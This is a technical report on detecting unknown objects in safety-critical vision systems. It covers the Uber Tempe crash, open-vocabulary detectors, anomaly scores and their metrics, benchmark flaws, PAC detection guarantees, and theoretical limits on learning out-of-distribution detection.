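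In the best documented case, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself at night with a human operator on board, and the woman was not at a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

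| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
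| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software combined cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so it was more than an image detector. One of its classes was "pedestrian", but it never gave her that label. Each time her label changed, the software discarded her tracking history and could no longer use her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It also assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay still, and treated it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

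The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Uber expected the operator to step in, but she had been looking down towards her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB also criticised the operator's distraction and Uber's inadequate safety culture, so the labels were only one of several causes.

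People and bicycles were both known classes, so this was not strictly an unknown unknown, but the case shows that an unusual combination of known objects can be as confusing as a new type of object. More importantly, the software had a category for unknown objects and put her in it 5.2 seconds before the crash, which was partly a success by the standard of problem II.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could still have stopped. It needed roughly 42 metres under the software's braking limits, which allowed a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, reached gradually. A requirement to detect unknown objects therefore has to state what the rest of the system should assume about them, and it is dangerous to assume by default that they cannot move. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

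### Whether open-vocabulary detectors remove the difficulty

An open-vocabulary detector takes its list of classes as text when it runs. In a typical design, one network turns each class name into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and another turns each candidate region of the image into a vector of the same length. The class score measures how closely the two vectors match. Training on huge numbers of captioned images teaches the networks to produce similar vectors for an image and its description. The detector can therefore often find a balloon even if nobody drew boxes around balloons in its training images.

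*Auto-Vocabulary 3D Object Detection* (2025) writes the three-dimensional version of the task as

B = F(P, V)

Here P is the sensor data, V is the user-supplied vocabulary and B is the resulting set of labelled boxes. Every label must come from V. If V contains only "aeroplane", "helicopter" and "drone", a balloon is again an unlisted object. Su, Huang and Chen (2026), in *OOVDet*, report that existing detectors often assign such objects to a similar listed class with high confidence. Conventional detectors fail in the same way. Some models offer a "prompt-free" mode that needs no list from the user, but *Identifying the Unknown* (2026) explains that this mode matches objects against a fixed built-in vocabulary.

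Open-vocabulary detection makes requirements easier to read and change. A reviewer can check a list of words much more easily than thousands of training labels, and adding "hot-air balloon" takes seconds, although someone still has to think of adding it. But the training data are so large and varied that it is harder to say which classes are known. An applicant who builds on somebody else's model may be unable to show which objects its training images contained, and learning assurance depends on knowing this.

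Open-vocabulary detectors are harder to test because the wording of the prompt affects the result. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) tested four of these detectors with different phrases for the same class, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". On one set of everyday photographs, the gap between the best and worst phrase averaged 23.4 points of AP for Grounding DINO, a widely used model, and 5.3 points for OWLv2. In one image, a third detector drew the same box around a person for two prompts, with a score of 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". At a threshold of 0.10, it would report the person only if the developer had chosen "person" as the prompt. An air taxi that relied on such a detector to check for people below it could miss someone because of that choice.

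Thakur and Singhal conclude that the choice of prompt is part of the system under evaluation. Ten classes with six possible wordings each give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible prompt lists. Developers can avoid testing them all by fixing one list before the tests and putting it under the same change control as the software, but they then lose much of the flexibility that made the detector attractive. Running several wordings and combining the boxes improved some models but made others worse, and each extra wording required another pass through the detector.

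Verification also depends on keeping the list fixed. With a fixed list, the text vectors are constants and the detector has a fixed set of classes, so in principle engineers can analyse it like any other detector. If an operator changes one word, the detector's function changes even when its weights are frozen, as EASA requires, and the earlier proof or test result no longer covers the system in use.

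An engineer could try to avoid naming classes by prompting the detector with "object" or "obstacle". Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested this on 179 real street images, each with one labelled item such as a toy or another small obstacle on the road. They counted an item as found if a box with a score of at least 0.1 overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5. The table gives their results for Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, a faster model.

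| Prompt | Grounding DINO: found | Grounding DINO: other boxes | YOLO-World: found | YOLO-World: other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 154 | 1,888 | 22 | 0 |
| "object . animal . person" | 167 | 2,540 | 84 | 561 |
| "object on the street" | 162 | 2,033 | 133 | 197 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 118 | 1,562 | 9 | 1 |
| "something on the street" | 100 | 2,400 | 40 | 71 |

A conventional Faster R-CNN found only 37 of the 179 items, so open-vocabulary detection is an improvement. But in the best result in the table, the detector still missed 12 items (7%) and drew about 14 other boxes per image. Mütze and colleagues count those boxes as false positives, but they also say the data set does not label every object in its images. Some of the boxes may therefore contain real objects, the same difficulty that Hosoya and colleagues described. The phrase closest to a safety requirement, "obstacle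 on the street", did badly with both models, so a definition that is clear to engineers may not work as a prompt.

An object's position also affected whether it was detected. Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of each of several selected street scenes and used an image generator to add an object at a random place on the road in each copy. Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in some parts of a scene and almost never in others. This was still true when every added object was a robot, and the areas with repeated misses differed between scenes, prompts and models. Testers who place many types of object in the same spot could therefore learn more about that spot than about the objects.

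## Measuring how detectors treat unknown objects

Once testers have decided which unknown objects a detector must find, they need to count how often each of three outcomes occurs. The detector may draw a box around an unknown object and flag it as unknown, draw a box around it and label it as a known class, or return no box. Most flagging methods work only on boxes the detector has already returned, and several common metrics leave out objects the detector did not box.

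### Scoring the detector's boxes

The simplest approach leaves the trained detector unchanged and calculates an anomaly score for each box. Some scores use the logits, which are the raw class values from the network's last layer. The softmax function turns the logits c into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(c_j) / Σ exp(c_m)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class probabilities, and a low value suggests an unknown object. It depends only on the differences between the logits. For example, a detector might give a box on a real drone logits of 9 for drone, 5 for helicopter and 4 for aeroplane, and a box on a balloon logits of 3, −1 and −2 for the same classes. The maximum probability is 0.976 in both cases, so this score does not distinguish the balloon from the drone.

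The energy score also reflects the overall size of the logits:

E = −log Σ exp(c_m)

The energy score is −9.02 for the drone and −3.02 for the balloon. Higher energy suggests an unknown object, so the score separates the two here. It would fail if the balloon produced logits as large as a drone's.

Other scores use features, the list of numbers that the network holds for each box just before it calculates the logits. A nearest-neighbour score stores the features of the training objects and measures the distance from a new box to, say, the fifth closest of them. The Mahalanobis distance M compares the new features z with the average μ of the closest known class:

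M² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. A box that is 4 units from the average in the first feature alone has a distance of 4, but the same difference in the second feature alone gives a distance of 1.

Computing a feature score for a box requires features specific to that box. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya and colleagues could not obtain these from the last layers of YOLOv8, so they cropped features from an earlier layer. Developers of runway detectors, who often use YOLO, would face the same limitation.

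Each score also needs a threshold. Montoya and colleagues set theirs to accept 95% of detections of known objects, so it wrongly flags the other 5% as unknown. Choosing a threshold that guarantees a detection rate for unknown objects is harder.

### Training with an "unknown" class

Developers can instead give the detector an extra output for unknown objects, but training it to use that output requires examples. Some methods, such as that of Fontanel and colleagues, treat unlabelled regions that look like objects as unknown. Another method, VOS, generates artificial features near the edges of the known classes.

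Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, leave the detector unchanged and train a small second model to predict whether a box contains any object, known or unknown. The second model uses the box's size and position, the class confidence and a measure of how strongly the detector's last hidden layer responds. Training takes minutes and about 400 images, but people must first label unknown objects in those images. The labelled objects are then known unknowns, so good results on them would be weak evidence of how the method handles objects that nobody labelled.

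### Why a score cannot flag a missing box

Developers usually choose the confidence threshold that gives the best mAP on known classes, so unknown objects don't affect the choice. The anomaly score, which has its own threshold, is applied only to detections that pass the confidence threshold.

If the highest-confidence box on a balloon has a confidence of 0.2 and the confidence threshold is 0.5, the detector deletes the box before its anomaly score is calculated. The balloon then does not appear in the output, however good the scoring method is. Lowering the confidence threshold would keep some of these boxes, but it would also keep more false ones.

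A runtime monitor that only scores boxes also can't detect objects that the detector misses. It can catch a balloon labelled as a drone, but it has nothing to check when the detector draws no box around the balloon.

### What the metrics count

The table lists the six most common metrics. Higher values are better for AUROC and the last two metrics, and lower values are better for the other three.

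| Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute open-set error (AOSE) | How many times the detector labels an unknown object as a known class | Ignored objects |
| Wilderness impact (WI) | AOSE divided by the number of other boxes with known-class labels | Ignored objects |
| AUROC | The chance that a random box from the unknown-object images has a higher anomaly score than a random box from the known-object images | Ignored objects, and whether the box fits anything |
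| FPR95 | The share of boxes from the unknown-object images that pass as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known detections | The same as AUROC |
| Unknown recall | The share of labelled unknown objects that have a well-placed box marked "unknown" | False alarms, and objects that nobody labelled |
| Unknown average precision (AP) | The area under the precision-recall curve for the "unknown" label | Performance at the threshold in use; real objects without labels count as errors |

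FPR95 is the share of unknown objects accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate, the share of known objects flagged as unknown, which is always 5% at that threshold.

Another weakness of wilderness impact (WI) is that its denominator includes false boxes. If a detector labels 30 balloons as drones and returns 600 other known-class boxes, WI is 30/600, or 0.05. If it also draws 400 drone boxes on clouds, WI improves to 30/1,000, or 0.03, even though the detector has become worse.

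Published results show that one metric can improve while others worsen. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (Sarkar, Chudasama and colleagues, 2024) reports results for OpenDet, a detector with an "unknown" output, on test sets with 20, 40 and 60 unknown classes. From 20 to 60 unknown classes, unknown AP fell from 14.9% to 4.4% and AOSE rose from 11,286 to 18,250, but WI improved slightly, from 14.95% to 14.24%.

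Unknown recall is closest to what a safety engineer wants to know, but a detector can raise it by drawing "unknown" boxes everywhere. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) therefore limits each detector to 100 boxes per image, which makes comparisons between methods fairer. That limit is still very high for an aircraft. At 30 images a second, it allows 3,000 boxes a second, and a collision-avoidance system could not respond to most of them.

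### An excellent AUROC with 10% recall

Suppose testers run the air-traffic detector on images that contain 50 balloons and no known objects. It boxes five of the balloons and leaves the other 45 unboxed. On a separate set of images, it returns 100 correct boxes around known aircraft.

The testers calculate an anomaly score for each of the 105 boxes. Four of the balloon boxes score higher than all 100 aircraft boxes, and the fifth scores higher than 97 of them. There are 5 × 100 = 500 pairs of one balloon box and one aircraft box, and the balloon box scores higher in 4 × 100 + 97 = 497 of them. AUROC is therefore 497/500, or 0.994.

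A threshold that accepts 95 of the 100 aircraft boxes flags all five balloon boxes, so FPR95 is 0. AOSE and WI are also 0 because no balloon keeps the label "drone". Unknown recall is only 5/50, or 10%, and unknown AP cannot exceed 0.10. If the developers raised the confidence threshold until only the highest-scoring balloon still had a box, AUROC would rise to 1 and unknown recall would fall to 2%.

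Real detectors also show high AUROC with low recall of unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues trained RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, on driving images and scored its boxes with the Mahalanobis distance. On unknown objects from COCO, AUROC was 99.1% and unknown recall was 25.0%. On unknown objects from Open Images, another large photograph collection, AUROC was 99.7% and recall was 14.9%.

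### Faults in the standard test

Montoya and colleagues also examined the benchmark that most earlier work on scoring boxes had used. Detectors in this benchmark are trained on either Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or the BDD100K driving images, then tested on images from COCO and Open Images that should contain no known objects. If those images contain none, every box in them is an error, and testers can calculate AUROC without checking where the boxes are.

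Some of the supposedly unknown images contained known Pascal VOC classes. People or parts of people appeared in 106 images, and dining tables in 142. The evaluation would therefore count a correct box around a person in these images as an error and penalize a score that rated the box as normal.

Many images also contributed nothing to the results. Faster R-CNN trained on driving images returned no box above its threshold in 59% of the Open Images set and 45% of the COCO set, so the published AUROC for Open Images is based on only about 40% of that set.

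The team removed the contaminated images, partly by manual inspection, and added new ones for a total of 7,767. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, they separated near unknowns, which resemble a known class, from far ones. Zebras are near because they resemble horses, and laptops because they resemble televisions. They called the unknown objects for the driving detectors "farther" because those images were the least similar to the training data.

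The table gives each detector's highest unknown recall across all scores. In each cell, the first percentage is for COCO images and the second is for Open Images.

| Detector | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.1 / 16.9 | 11.0 / 6.9 | 4.2 / 3.4 |
| Faster R-CNN trained with VOS | 27.8 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 7.5 | 6.0 / 6.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 18.8 / 11.0 | 12.7 / 7.0 | 4.8 / 4.7 |
| RT-DETR | 23.0 / 24.8 | 6.8 / 12.6 | 25.0 / 14.9 |

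These figures are generous, because the best score differs from cell to cell and nobody could pick it in advance without examples of the unknown objects. GEN, a score based on the class probabilities, was best for Faster R-CNN on near COCO objects, with a recall of 26.1%, but its recall was zero with RT-DETR on the same images. Good results with one detector are therefore weak evidence that a score will work with another.

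RT-DETR's high recall on the farther objects also needs to be interpreted with caution, because the team started from a version already trained on COCO, which includes labelled examples of many objects that the test treats as unknown.

Near objects were easier to find but more often mistaken for known classes. To compare datasets of different sizes, the team divided the number of unknown objects labelled as known by the total number of unknown objects. For Faster R-CNN with GEN on COCO images, this share was 14.3% for near objects and 8.7% for far ones. About 60% of near objects and 80% of far objects were neither labelled as known nor correctly flagged as unknown, so they had no usable box. For the driving detector with its best score, the share without a usable box was about 95%.

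An anomaly score can only change whether a detected object is mistaken for a known one or flagged as unknown, so even a perfect anomaly score would have found only about 40% of the near objects and 20% of the far ones. For the air-traffic detector, this suggests that an unfamiliar type of helicopter would be more likely than a loose advertising banner to get a wrong label, and the banner would be more likely to get no box. The comparison with farther objects is less certain because those detectors also had different training images and known classes.

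### Specialised methods against a simple baseline

Hosoya and colleagues tested whether methods designed for unknown objects do better than an ordinary detector. They used their own version of the task, in which unknown objects belong to the same super-class as the known ones, so that it was clear which objects the detectors should find.

One study randomly divided 96 types of animal from Open Images into four parts, and did the same with 24 types of vehicle. It treated each part in turn as known and the other three as unknown. For 200 bird species, it treated three parts as known and one as unknown. For traffic signs, it grouped 400 types by how often they appear in the same images, to imitate a car driving into a new region, and treated the largest group, with 230 types, as known.

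The baseline needs no extra training. It computes the ratio of a box's highest class score to its second highest, and labels the box "unknown" if the ratio is below a set value. The table shows unknown AP in per cent, averaged over the divisions. ORE, VOS and OpenDet are specialised methods, and FCOS is a one-stage detector.

| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
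| ORE | 15.6 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 0.4 |
| VOS | 6.1 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| OpenDet | 33.0 | 14.4 | 27.0 | 9.9 |
| FCOS with the ratio test | 41.8 | 18.7 | 24.7 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with the ratio test | 34.2 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 3.0 |

The baseline scored highest on animals and vehicles, and OpenDet scored highest on birds and traffic signs. ORE and VOS did worse than at least one baseline in every column, even though both used example images of unknown objects to set their thresholds. OpenDet clearly led on traffic signs, but Hosoya and colleagues consider its score of 9.9% too low for practical use. They also saw detectors draw two boxes on one object, one with a known label and one marked "unknown", so an aircraft's other systems would have to determine which label to use.

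OpenDet had the best scores on AOSE and WI, but Hosoya and colleagues argue that these metrics had misled researchers. Both metrics cover unknown objects mistaken for known ones but not known objects mistaken for unknown ones. Earlier studies also calculated each metric at a single confidence threshold, which was 0.05 for AOSE and, for WI, the threshold where recall of known objects is 0.8. The ranking of the methods changed when the team varied the threshold. A developer whose detector runs at a threshold of 0.5 therefore cannot tell from published AOSE figures which method would mistake the fewest unknown objects for known ones in service.

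Unknown AP avoids this by covering all thresholds, but like any AP, it does not show how the detector behaves at the threshold the aircraft will use.

### How far results had moved by late 2026

Tang and colleagues returned to the same tests in November 2026. They had noticed that detectors often label some overlapping boxes on one object as known and others as unknown. Their method groups these boxes and uses the whole region they cover to make one decision for the group.

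The new method raised unknown AP on birds to 40.5%, from 27.0% for OpenDet. The gains were much smaller on traffic signs, where AP rose from 9.9% to 13.0%, and on vehicles, where it reached 19.8% against 18.7% for the FCOS baseline. On unknown animals, the baseline did better, at 41.8% against 38.6%, but the new method was much better at detecting known animals, with an AP of 42.2% against 30.3%.

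*NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result about the missing boxes. For a detector trained on 20 COCO classes, 67.3% of 15,704 objects from the other 60 classes had at least one internal candidate box that covered them properly. When the detector could assign only its known classes, it gave every one of these objects a known label, and it labelled 66% of trucks as cars.

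The team then added a "not known" output meant to cover both unknown objects and background. Almost all the unknown objects now received the right label, but the detector's final output included only 0.5% of them. The detector keeps 100 boxes per image, and background took most of those places because it looked even less like a known class than the unknown objects did. Reversing the order of the "not known" scores raised unknown recall to 37.6%. Training a separate part of the network to predict how well each box fits an object raised it to 43.5%.

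The best earlier method in their comparison found 24.6%, so this is a large improvement. Part of the gain came from marking more boxes as "unknown", but with equal numbers of such boxes the detector still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the other methods. The result also suggests that many ignored objects are recoverable, since the detector had already located them and then discarded the boxes. Miller and colleagues found that many known objects were missed for a similar reason.

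Zhang and colleagues also tried to assign each unknown object to a broader group, such as animal or vehicle. This could help the rest of the system predict whether an object might move, which Uber's software got wrong in Tempe. With 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, their method correctly grouped 49.5% of the unknown objects it had found. That is better than the four methods they compared it with, but too unreliable to justify assuming that an object will stay still.

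Recall also depends heavily on the test labels. Zhang, Lu and Betz removed a few ambiguous images from an existing test set of 897 and increased the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853. Their own detector's recall fell from 48.1% to 39.2%, and that of an older detector, CAT, from 15.9% to 9.6%. These percentages are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are not comparable with the 43.5% above, which uses 0.5 alone.

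AOSE also rose, from 104 to 308 for their detector and from 1,296 to 3,755 for another detector, OW-DETR. Since 3,755 is about twice the number of labelled unknown objects, AOSE must include several boxes on some objects, so it is not a count of distinct objects.

Open-vocabulary detectors can do better on some tests, such as Mütze and colleagues' street images, although their training data may have included similar items.

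Even with better bounding boxes, recognising what is inside them would remain a problem. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed objects such as nuts, grains and pieces of glass as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. Each image shows one object on a plain blue background, so the object does not need to be located. They tested 22 anomaly scores on these images and concluded that reliable detection of unknown objects remains unsolved, even for objects very unlike the known classes.

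### Evidence from aviation images

None of these tests uses images of other air traffic or of a runway seen from an approaching aircraft. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) comes closest, adding a benchmark of remote-sensing images that show the ground from above. An air taxi's landing camera also points down, but from a much lower height, and it is used to detect smaller objects, such as people.

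The results may not carry over to aviation. Most of the test images are everyday photographs, in which objects are often large and close, while another aircraft may cover only a few pixels when the detector first needs to find it. Traffic signs, which are also often small in street images, had by far the lowest unknown AP in tests by Hosoya and colleagues and in later tests by Tang and colleagues.

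Developers could build a first aviation test from data they already have by leaving one known class out of training. They might remove every image that shows a helicopter from the training data, train the air-traffic detector on aeroplanes and drones only, and count how many helicopters it boxes, mislabels and ignores. They would need to repeat this with each class left out in turn, because the choice has a large effect on the results. In Hosoya and colleagues' vehicle test, unknown AP for the FCOS baseline ranged from 14.2% to 24.7% depending on which types were known. The helicopter test would probably overstate how often the detector boxes a banner or a balloon, because helicopters are near unknowns, which resemble the known classes more closely.

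## Guaranteeing a detection rate for unseen categories

An anomaly-score threshold that accepts 95% of known objects does not limit how many unknown objects also pass. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) reports that 60% to 96% of unknown inputs passed at such thresholds in OpenOOD, a standard set of image-classification tests. For safety, it makes more sense to limit the share of unknown objects that pass and accept the resulting false alarm rate.

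*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presented the first guarantee on the detection rate for unseen categories that holds under fairly general conditions. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the detection rate is close to a chosen target with high probability. The method decides whether single items, such as insects in a water sample, belong to a known class, and it does not have to find the items first.

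### Recovering the scores of unknown objects

The method uses a clean sample, which contains only known classes, and a mixed sample, which comes from operation. A share α of the items in the mixed sample are unknown, but nobody has marked which ones. For the air-traffic detector, the clean sample could be boxes that people have confirmed to contain aeroplanes, helicopters or drones, and the mixed sample could be all the boxes from several months of flights.

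An anomaly detector trained on known items gives every item a score. Let F_0(x) be the share of known items that score x or less, and let F_a(x) and F_m(x) be the same shares for unknown items and for the mixture. Then

F_m(x) = (1 − α)F_0(x) + αF_a(x)

and therefore

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α)F_0(x)) / α

Developers can estimate F_0 and F_m from the samples, so if they know α they can calculate F_a without a single labelled unknown item. If the system flags everything that scores above x, F_a(x) is the share of unknown items it misses. The algorithm has four steps:

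1. Score every item in both samples.
2. At each score that occurs, calculate F_0 and F_m.
3. Calculate F_a from the formula.
4. Choose the highest score at which F_a is no more than q, the target miss rate, and flag every item above it.

Choosing the highest such score keeps false alarms to a minimum. The table shows an invented example with α = 0.1.

| Threshold | F_0 | F_m | F_a (unknown items missed) | False alarm rate |
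|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.541 | 0.01 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.724 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.820 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.880 | 0.25 | 5% |

With q = 0.05, the algorithm sets the threshold at 4. The usual method, which accepts 95% of known items, would set it at 6 and miss a quarter of the unknown items.

The detection guarantee does not depend on the quality of the anomaly score, but the false alarm rate does. If the score could not distinguish known from unknown items at all, the system would have to flag 95% of all items to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

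### The sample size

Theorem 1 covers the error that comes from estimating F_0 and F_m with finite samples. Suppose each sample contains n independent items, and

n > ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a threshold that detects at least a fraction 1 − η of unknown items, where η = q + ε. The term ε is an allowance for sampling error, and δ is the chance that the samples were too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. The paper introduces η as the detection rate, but in the theorem it is the tolerated miss rate.

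With q = ε = δ = 0.05, the guaranteed detection rate is 90%. The factors without α multiply to about 874, and the table shows the effect of α.

| Share of unknown items (α) | ((2 − α)/α)² | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 7,900 |
| 0.1 | 361 | 315,000 |
| 0.01 | 39,601 | 34.6 million |
| 0.001 | about 4 million | 3.5 billion |

When unknown items are rare, estimating F_a takes a lot of data because the formula subtracts two similar numbers and divides the small difference by α. In the invented example, if F_m at threshold 4 came out as 0.734 instead of 0.724, the estimated miss rate would be 14% instead of 4%. In the worst case, the errors in the two curves add up, and the error in F_a is (2 − α)/α times the error in each curve. This factor is 19 for α = 0.1 and 199 for α = 0.01. To keep the error in F_a below 0.05 when α = 0.01, developers must know both curves to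 within about 0.00025. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of n, so the required sample size grows with the square of this factor.

Increasing confidence by reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% nearly doubles the sample size, while halving ε quadruples it. A guaranteed detection rate of 95%, with q = ε = 0.025, would therefore require 1.26 million items in each sample at α = 0.1.

The sample has to be this large mainly because nobody knows which items are unknown. About 740 labelled unknown items would be enough to estimate F_a to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, under the statistical inequality that the proof uses. If one item in 100 is unknown, people would have to inspect about 74,000 items to find that many, far fewer than 34.6 million. Developers who can afford to label items collected in operation may therefore be better off doing so.

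### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on synthetic items with nine measurements each. For known items, every measurement varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For unknown items, three or four of the nine varied around 3 instead. The anomaly detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to items it separates in few splits. The table shows average results over 100 runs with q = 0.05.

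| α | Recall, n = 100 | Recall, n = 10,000 | False alarm rate, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71.0% | 91.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.05 | 82.6% | 94.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.10 | 90.6% | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.20 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.50 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 1.4% |

The worst result, 71.0%, came from mixed samples of 100 items that contained one unknown item on average. With 10,000 items, recall was close to the target except at the smallest α.

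The theorem requires much larger samples than these results suggest are necessary. At n = 10,000, it would have required 38 to 931 times as many items, depending on α, to guarantee the recall that 95 of the 100 runs achieved. Smaller samples may therefore work in practice, but a developer who relied on them would have only experimental evidence, not a guarantee.

On six standard tabular datasets, including satellite readings and measurements of printed letters, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. In an extended version of the work, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) reported rates from 0.06% to 85.05% on tabular data. The false alarm rate that comes with the guarantee therefore varies enormously from one task to another.

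The two image datasets are more relevant to a camera, and the results on them were worse. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the known classes were 1, 3 and 7. At a target recall of 95%, the false alarm rate was 40.4% for α = 0.1 and 33.4% for α = 0.4. In Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, 200 classes were treated as known and 800 as unknown. At α = 0.1, the system found 90.2% of the unknown images but also flagged 62.0% of the known ones. An air-traffic detector that flagged six in ten ordinary aircraft as unknown would be of little use. The Tiny ImageNet test used a simple score from a classifier's probabilities, and the MNIST test applied an isolation forest directly to the images. Better scores could reduce the false alarms, but the theorem does not limit the false alarm rate.

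### Whether the assumptions hold in flight

**Future unknown objects must come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample.** The guarantee still holds if the share of unknown objects changes after the threshold is set, but not if their types or appearance change. Suppose developers collect their mixed sample in winter and set a threshold that catches 90% of unknown objects. If a fifth of the unknown objects in summer are balloons, and the threshold catches none of them but still catches 90% of the others, recall falls to 72%.

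Even if the distribution stays fixed, the guarantee covers only the average detection rate across unknown objects. A detector could meet a 90% target and miss every balloon, as long as balloons made up no more than a tenth of unknown objects. Liu and colleagues also say that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, such as someone who disguises a drone to avoid detection. When missing even one object is a serious threat, they see little alternative to collecting more data or accepting more false alarms.

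**Developers must know α or an upper limit on it.** Nobody has a reasonable estimate of α for unknown objects in the sky, though biologists may have one for an insect survey. An upper limit preserves the detection guarantee if every threshold flags at least as large a share of unknown objects as of known ones. The limit must also be close to the true value. When Liu and colleagues gave the algorithm values of α that were too high by 0.002 to 0.01, recall rose by 0.01 to 0.05, but the false alarm rate rose by as much as 0.336.

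In the invented example, the true value of α is 0.10. If developers assume 0.11, the calculated miss rate at threshold 4 rises from 4% to 11%. It is still 6% at threshold 3, so the algorithm chooses an even lower threshold, and more than 40% of known items cause false alarms. If developers assume 0.09, the algorithm chooses threshold 5 and misses 10% of unknown items, twice the target.

Unlabelled data alone cannot determine α, the fraction of items that are unknown. Liu and colleagues explain that a mixture with 10% unknown items is indistinguishable from one with 20% if half of those unknown items look exactly like known ones. They tried nine ways to estimate α, all of which need extra assumptions about how much known and unknown items differ. Several worked well with enough data, but two tended to underestimate α, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

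People could instead inspect a random sample. If they found no unknown objects in 3,000 boxes, they could be 95% confident that α was below about 0.1%. But using that limit in the theorem would require 3.5 billion items per sample. A looser limit of 1% would reduce this to 34.6 million but cause many more false alarms.

**The items must be independent.** A camera that films a balloon for 20 seconds at 30 images a second records 600 images, but they provide little more information than one independent item. An aircraft that met one independent object a minute would need about 577,000 flight hours to collect 34.6 million.

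**Every object must receive a score.** This assumption fails for an object detector, which often draws no box around an unknown object. Such an object is missing from the mixed sample, so F_a describes only the unknown objects that the detector boxed. If the detector boxes 40% of unknown objects and the threshold catches 90% of those, the system finds 36% of unknown objects, even though the theorem still holds. Boxes mistakenly drawn on clouds would also count as unknown items in the mixed sample, so the system could meet its target largely by flagging clouds.

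Developers could avoid missing boxes by scoring every position in a grid over the image, but this would make α much smaller. If one image in 100 contains a balloon, and the balloon occupies one of 2,400 grid positions, α is 1 in 240,000. The theorem would then require about 200 trillion positions in each sample, and neighbouring positions are not independent.

### Learning from known objects alone

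Developers often have no mixed sample, and many anomaly scores use only known objects. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether any algorithm can learn to recognise unknown objects from known ones alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

They consider a set of possible worlds, each with one distribution of known items and one of unknown items. The algorithm A sees n known items, S, and produces a rule A(S) that classifies known items and flags unknown ones. Detection is learnable if, in every one of these worlds,

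E[R(A(S))] − inf R(h) ≤ r(n)

R is the average error in that world, inf R(h) is the lowest error that rules in the chosen model class can approach, and r(n) is a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows. The same r(n) must apply to every world.

This goal is stricter than a guaranteed detection rate because R includes false alarms. A system that flags everything has perfect recall but does not meet this goal, so the impossibility results below do not contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem.

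| Possible worlds | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| All worlds, including those where known and unknown items overlap | No, unless the model class is trivial |
| All worlds without overlap, with a model class of finite VC dimension | No, under mild conditions |
| All worlds without overlap, with one known class and finitely many possible inputs | Under mild conditions, only if the model class contains almost every possible rule |
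| Finitely many distributions of known items, with bounded inputs | Only if the compatibility condition holds |

Overlap between known and unknown objects makes learning impossible because the best label depends on how common the unknown objects are. For example, a distant drone and a distant bird may produce the same few pixels. The better label for those pixels, "drone" or "unknown", depends on how common birds are, which can't be estimated from training data without birds.

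Removing the overlap does not solve the problem, because any finite set of training images leaves gaps between them that could contain either unseen examples of known classes or unknown objects. The second row of the table applies to most practical neural networks, because their VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used in generalisation bounds, is finite.

Digital images technically meet the condition of finitely many inputs, but the number of possible 640 × 480 colour images has about 2.2 million digits. No practical network can represent almost every way of dividing these images into known and unknown.

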